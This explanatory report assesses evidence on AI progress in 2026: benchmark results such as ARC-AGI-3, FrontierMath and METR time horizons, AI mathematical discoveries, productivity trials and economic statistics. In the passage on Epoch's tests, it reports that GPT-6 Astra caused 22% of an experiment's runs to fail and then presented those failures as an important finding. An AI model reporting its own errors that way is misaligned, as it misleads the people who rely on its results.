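Memory made far more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness.

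Astra's two scores measure different things, so neither is the true one. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter is closer to the product customers use, and arguably to the conditions for human players, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that Astra's records relied on "heavy prompt optimization", but the adapter instead changes how much the model remembers.

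However, many news outlets wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

That is still a large gain. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored even 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and Astra doubled that within six weeks. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The human players were members of the public, whom ARC Prize hadn't chosen for their skill at puzzles.

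Astra's result undermines the claim that AI can only repeat what it has seen, since the model had to discover the games' rules as it played. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test, and they don't show how well Astra's ability to discover rules carries over to a hospital or a law firm.

### FrontierMath's hardest problems

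Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, created and runs the FrontierMath benchmark. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems that could take a specialist weeks. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra model had scored about 98%, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

This benchmark had faults too. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The two scores therefore come from slightly different tests, but removing seven problems and correcting others can't account for the rise from 5% to 98%.

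A more serious worry is that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, and has had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch kept some back to guard against this. A model that misses only one problem in 43 must have solved nearly all of the held-back problems too, so OpenAI's access to the others doesn't explain the score.

FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, usually a number or a formula. A model can find the right answer without being able to prove it, which would not satisfy a mathematician. The score shows that AI can get through very difficult calculations and arguments when someone else has chosen the question and knows that it has an answer. Researchers often have to choose the question themselves, without knowing whether it has an answer.

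### METR's time horizons

METR tries to express AI's ability in a unit that people understand, the time a person takes to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The paper found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months.

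AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, opens with a typical statement, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. AI usually finishes the tasks several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers arrive at such a number. They pay skilled people to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and average the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

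P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which this chance is 1/2, and k determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/k).

On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The gap is large because the curve is shallow. These figures imply that k is about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by only a third. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% requires a task nearly 11 times shorter. If k were 2, a task half as long would be enough, and the 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 24 minutes.

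A shallow curve also shows that a task's length only roughly predicts how hard it is for AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks suit the model can therefore do much better than the average suggests, but choosing shorter tasks is not enough to make up for lacking that knowledge.

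For many jobs, even 80% reliability is too low. If the curve for Opus 4.5 held up to 99% reliability, the horizon would be about seven seconds. That figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them. A few broken tasks would also invalidate the result, since no model can score 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

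The growth in time horizons has held up under several checks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises almost steadily outside that range. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means part of the progress between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and the models of early 2025 was easier than it appears on METR's chart, but the same is not true of later progress.

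METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it often fails. Few of METR's tasks are long enough for the newest models to fail often, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of results. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. A correction to the statistical method in March reduced the estimate to about 12 hours. Claims that a newer model has a horizon of days or weeks on the same tasks are mostly extrapolation.

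METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

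These results support METR's earlier point that even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because most work involves other people, knowledge of a particular workplace and goals that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people who share the chart often imply instead that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The chart is good evidence of rapid progress on well-specified technical tasks, but the November results are a reason not to assume the same rate of progress on other kinds of tasks.

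### Discoveries with no answer key

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem nobody had solved, so new discoveries avoid some of the weaknesses of benchmarks. But someone has to establish that a result is correct, that it is new, and that AI was responsible for it.

In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of more than a thousand Erdős problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that other people had already published. This was useful, but it was a literature search rather than new mathematics, and Weil deleted his announcement.

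A stronger case followed in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, the language used for the Riemann proof. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had solved the problem more or less by itself, and he knew of no earlier solution. Erdős's wording allowed a trivial answer, so people first had to decide what he probably meant.

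Epoch AI has tried to avoid such doubts by collecting unsolved problems from mathematicians who have worked on them. In March 2026, two people used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. His confirmation is better evidence than a company's announcement because he knew the subject well and had no stake in the model.

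OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In July it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks, and it published a proof. In September it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. On 6 October, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model.

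Many of the 722 manuscripts include Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Specialists have to check those themselves, and a small field can't absorb hundreds of papers quickly. The count also doesn't measure importance, since most correct theorems interest only a few people. Prize claims take even longer to settle because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, requires a solution to be published and then to win general acceptance over at least two years.

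Even a correct proof doesn't show how the model produced it. Outsiders can't repeat the work while the model is unreleased, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how many attempts the model made and how much the company's staff helped. These details matter for predicting how much research such a model could do alone.

On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, but the main dispute is over who deserves the credit. The *New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzymes may be real either way, but if the group's account is right, the announcement is weak evidence that Claude can make a discovery from public knowledge, because the group may have supplied the essential step. A fair test would give the model only what was public before the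 group's work and see whether it reached the same idea. A suggestion about parasitic DNA from Google's "AI co-scientist" raised the same doubt on a smaller scale.

Mathematics is a stronger case for AI as a discoverer than biology, where researchers also have to confirm a result in a laboratory.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a *Nature* essay that human-level general intelligence had already arrived. They reasoned that a person doesn't have to be perfect, or good at everything, to count as generally intelligent, so a machine shouldn't have to be either. They also argued that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, so if a model converses like a person, wins medals in mathematics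 and helps to prove theorems, we should conclude that it is intelligent too. They denied that intelligence requires an able body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated mostly through text and a synthetic voice.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal that performance is not intelligence. A 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block supports their view. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would talk as well as a person, but few people would call it intelligent.

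Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine, because even short conversations can go in more ways than there are atoms in the universe. A real model has limited storage, so it can't win unfamiliar games or prove new theorems by looking everything up, and must have learned something more general. This counts against comparing today's models to a giant table, but it doesn't show that they think as people do.

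Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence". The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing how much of a dispute is verbal by forbidding the disputed term and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Chen and his colleagues could then list the tasks that models complete, and their critics could accept every item. If the only remaining question is whether completing those tasks deserves the honorific "intelligence", no experiment can answer it.

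But part of the disagreement is factual, and concerns what success on one task implies about others. If a person can prove a hard theorem, we can safely assume she can also follow a simple request and notice when a plan makes no sense, because these abilities usually go together in people. If they don't go together in machines, it is a mistake to infer general competence from impressive examples. METR's November results and the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that models quite often have one such ability without another, while ARC-AGI-3 shows that one supposed gap, in learning unfamiliar games, closed within six months. Researchers can settle this part of the argument by testing the same model on many kinds of task and measuring how well its success at one predicts its success at others.

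## Does AI raise output where it is used, including in AI research?

A model can score well on tests without helping the people who use it at work. They have to explain what they want, wait for an answer and check it, which can take longer than doing the task themselves. The most direct way to measure the net effect is to let people use AI for some tasks but not others and compare the results. Researchers have done this mostly with programmers, who adopted AI early and leave a detailed record of what they produce. Programming is also a large part of AI research, where extra output could lead to better AI, which could raise output again.

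### METR's trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which involved 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. When allowed to use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

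The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for how hard the tasks were. The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts predicted savings of 39% and 38%. In fact S was +0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with AI. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, so an employer who relied on their word would have been wrong even about the direction of the effect.

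Earlier experiments had found large time savings, including a 56% reduction in the time taken to write a simple web server. That was a standard exercise, and the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. The METR trial was harder for AI because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 143 hours of screen recordings, tested 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and found evidence for five. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The estimated slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to experts using the tools of early 2025.

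METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are compatible with no effect.

METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped more than these figures indicate, because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, though METR attributes this partly to the lower pay of $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

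A trial can miss a large effect if participants withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI but 20 without, as one participant said of the tasks he avoided submitting. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but a trial without the tenth task would find no saving. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post on LessWrong, a participant recalls holding back work that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

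Researchers can avoid the refusals by asking people how much AI helps them, but the answers are open to the same errors as in the first trial. A survey that METR (2026) published in May asked separately how much AI increased people's speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because people may use AI to do things quickly that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR calls such surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

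### More code than products

Records from companies and code-sharing sites cover far more work than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one firm after it ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) doubled. But a pull request can be any size, and people who know that managers want more of them can split their work into smaller ones.

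In the same study, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests written by AI were about 56% longer than others. The firm accepted them at the same rate, but they took 22% longer to get through the whole process, even compared with pull requests of similar size by the same person in the same month. Later the firm let AI review and automatically approve many changes. This saves time overall only if the AI reviewers catch the mistakes that people would have caught.

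In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched programmers who used AI tools with similar ones who didn't and tracked changes in their work. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

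Much less of this reached the public. MIT Sloan reports that the same programmers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no increase in total use. Programmers choose when to adopt AI, perhaps when a busy project begins, so matching may not remove every difference between the groups. Total use can also miss improvements, since people have limited time for apps and may replace an old one with a better one.

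The pattern makes sense if writing code was not the main thing holding these projects back. If a fraction f of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the project takes

1 − f + f/s

of its former time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding is 40% of a project and becomes four times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, or 70%, of its former time. Even instant coding would leave 60%. And if reviewing the code was 20% of the project and now takes a fifth longer, the 70% rises to 74%.

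Demirer and colleagues express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's effort and people's. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more AI is useless without more people. A standard formula for output with an elasticity of 0.25 is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI's effort, H is people's effort and the equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1, so does output. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26%.

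The elasticity reflects how people worked during the study, and firms can change how they work. The firm whose pull requests doubled made such a change when it let AI approve code changes. Working this way could raise output sharply without any improvement in the models, or it could let mistakes reach customers.

### Freelance projects, office tasks and laboratory work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete a whole project without a person's help. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it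 as at least as good.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5.

Some of this increase comes from better test conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. The spending limit per project also rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. These changes give a better idea of what AI can do for a client who is willing to pay, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

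Failures also add to the cost. A client who spent the full $150 on every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable one, and would still have to find out which ones were acceptable. AI can't yet do that checking reliably. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had tuned on older models accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as people did. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

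Clients could get better results by giving AI only the kinds of work it is good at, such as sound effects, logos and reports. Choosing short projects wouldn't help, because the models succeeded about as often on long ones. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which holds fairly well for programming but not for this mixture of work.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that its tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. For example, the index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client.

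Epoch AI ran a less tidy test by giving models its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. Yet if a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to reply, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

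A score of 65% can therefore be worth much less than 65% of an employee, since someone has to find and fix the mistakes. The value could rise quickly once nobody has to do that. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Epoch is one small employer and sets the standard itself, but it has no obvious reason to fail work that it could use.

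The need for physical work can also limit how much AI raises output. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. Half could use language models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the main sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group.

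So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a difference in that result. The separate tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a gap that could just about be due to chance. The pooled estimate across tasks was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might be more useful for teaching. But even with perfect instructions, a novice still has to learn to carry them out and wait just as long for the cells to grow.

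### When AI research could speed itself up

The boldest forecasts depend more on AI research than on any other industry. If AI raises output there by 30%, better models arrive sooner and can do more of the research on the next ones, whereas most industries would just produce 30% more. More efficient software also lets the same computers run more AI systems as researchers at once.

This loop doesn't necessarily run away, because discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. A simple model shows what it would take. Let R be all the research effort so far, and let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed set of computers. Suppose that each doubling of R multiplies S by 2ʳ. If AI does all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to S, so

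dR/dt = cRʳ,

where c is a constant. Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If the first took a year, all the rest would fit into the following seven years, so in practice something outside the model would have to stop the process. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI is improving itself.

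The loop therefore sustains acceleration only if r is greater than 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so r could be above or below 1.

The model also assumes that AI does all the work. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast. Computing power could also limit research. An agent may design a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but a company with enough chips for ten will have to wait to run the rest. AI can thus greatly speed up research for years without starting an intelligence explosion. Outsiders will find it hard to tell such a speedup from an intelligence explosion while companies are also buying more chips and hiring more people.

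### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Most figures on AI's role in AI research come from companies that sell AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. "Leads" refers to AL4, where AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

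Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. It is also hard to infer from the index how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

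Anthropic gave larger numbers in the documents for its share sale, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. It said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. It also said that its own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, was worth more than its payroll, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic described a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

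A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so these figures deserve more trust than a claim made on a podcast. But lines of code and the price of computing measure what goes into research, not what it discovers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by June, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as it had at the firm where pull requests doubled.

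Some research tasks have become easy for AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score 15 months later. Reproducing a known result is much easier than finding a new one, though researchers spend plenty of time on it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic outlined three futures: progress stalls, AI makes staff vastly more productive while people keep control of the direction, or AI improves itself without people. The company placed itself on the second path.

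OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in. A system that needs such help can be very useful, but it is still some way from the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

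### Outside checks on AI-driven research

METR's November study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence so far. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, training information and the results of unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own index of test results. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and found that growth in computing power didn't explain it.

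A pace of 1.9 is much smaller than a 45-fold increase in code. It is also far below what some employees estimated in informal Slack polls, where the highest answer was 12 times faster with the latest model. They may have overestimated, as METR's programmers did in 2025. But under Amdahl's law, the 12-fold estimate and the pace of 1.9 could both be right. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the rest, research would go 1.7 times as fast, which is about what METR's estimates imply for AI's contribution.

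The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which probably favours AI, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the pace may rise further as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace. That is consistent with METR's central estimate of just under double, though METR's range extends well above that.

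METR found that Anthropic's researchers used Claude mostly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to his summary, METR thought AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that development could accelerate further. So the study supports the first part of the feedback loop, in which AI helps people build better AI. It doesn't establish that r is greater than 1, because one comparison between two periods can't show whether each improvement makes the next one come faster.

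In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents without people doing the research alongside them. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly if it differs from their own. The result still agrees with Epoch's tests of office work, in which models were better at carrying out a defined task than at judging what was worth doing.

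Ramez Naam, who had criticised how people read AI benchmark charts, asked in September *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He read OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat, although its newer models kept setting records elsewhere. If the models were already getting much better at research, these tasks should be among the first to show it. METR's report, published two months later, makes it harder to say that nothing has sped up, but it concerns Anthropic, so it isn't evidence against his reading of OpenAI's results.

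Outsiders are unlikely to settle this question while companies decide what to release. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concluded that the existing evidence is too weak to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR's study was an improvement, but Anthropic's redactions make it hard for others to check. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

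## Is a transformation visible in economic statistics and market prices?

A firm can double the code it writes without making its country noticeably richer, because code is a small part of what a country produces and extra code isn't always worth much. Economists look for signs that AI is changing a whole economy in national statistics, which record what has already happened, and in bond prices, which depend on what investors expect.

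### Productivity

Labour productivity is the value of what people produce in an hour of work, adjusted for inflation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported on 5 November 2026 that US labour productivity had risen at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

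These are official figures, but AI can't explain all of the improvement, since the period began three years before ChatGPT. Productivity growth has also slowed recently while the use of AI has spread, which doesn't fit AI well as the cause. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised annual figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, and growth in the latest year was 2.1%.

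Chance could also account for much of the rise. Since 2007, annual productivity growth has typically differed from its average by about 1.5 percentage points. If each year is independent, the average over n years has a standard error of 1.5/√n, or about 0.6 points for the period since 2019, which is only slightly smaller than the 0.7-point increase. By the same formula, a rise of one point would take about nine years to reach two standard errors and a rise of a tenth of a point would take about 900, but growth of 30% a year would be obvious almost immediately.

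Revisions add to the uncertainty. In March 2026 the BLS (2026) raised its estimate of the productivity growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% because it had overestimated hours worked. Its output figures did not change. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, took the new data as a sign that AI's gains were starting to appear. He added that Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, now agreed.

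Fortune (2026) reported in May that the two main measures of productivity were moving in opposite directions. The second measure, total factor productivity (TFP), also allows for the machines, buildings and software that people work with. Roughly,

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour.

A boom in data centres could raise labour productivity before AI makes the rest of the economy more efficient, because output per hour rises when workers have more capital. Workers' share of income fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, which leaves about 47% for capital. At that share, giving workers 2% more capital raises output per hour by almost 1%, even if efficiency doesn't improve.

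### Adoption and jobs

The official measure of adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share using it had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. The survey counts a corner shop and a bank equally, so it understates how many people work at firms that use AI.

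Private surveys give higher figures for use but not for results. The consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, reported in August that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom described a survey of executives in a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). About 78% of firms used AI, but 91% said it had made no difference to their productivity over the past three years, and only 39% expected no difference over the next three. The executives' past sales forecasts had been accurate, but they have had little practice forecasting AI's effects.

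The evidence on jobs is clearest for young people. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from a private payroll company's records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But technology firms cut hiring after interest rates rose in 2022, which could produce a similar gap. In their original 2025 study, the researchers reduced this problem by comparing jobs within the same firm.

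A Danish study found no such effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired as many early-career workers as other workplaces did. Both studies could be right, since the Danish records end before companies had capable agents. Official American data also show no mass displacement, with layoffs little changed at 1.6 million in September 2026. Workers' share of income has fallen, as it would under automation, but the decline began around 2000.

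### Revenue and capital spending

AI companies' revenue figures are less reliable than the official statistics. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. In August Reuters cited one unnamed source who put Anthropic's above $65 billion. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so neither company had yet earned that much in a year. Even if both figures are right, they add up to about 0.4% of American GDP, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad.

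Capital spending is better documented, because the biggest spenders are listed companies that must publish accounts. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that America's five largest technology firms spent $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The spending is therefore good evidence that executives expect large profits, though such expectations can be wrong, as railway investors found. A firm can also profit by taking customers from its rivals, which wouldn't make the economy larger.

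### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect is by Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated the year before, used a result called Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the share of the economy those tasks represent, multiplied by the average saving on them. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares such estimates, writes this as

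TFP gain ≈ s × φ × L × π.

The table gives the meaning of each input and the value Acemoglu used.

| Input | Value | Basis | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| s: share of tasks AI could do, weighted by wages | 19.9% | A 2023 study that rated tasks by their exposure to language models | Probably too low, since agents can now do longer tasks |
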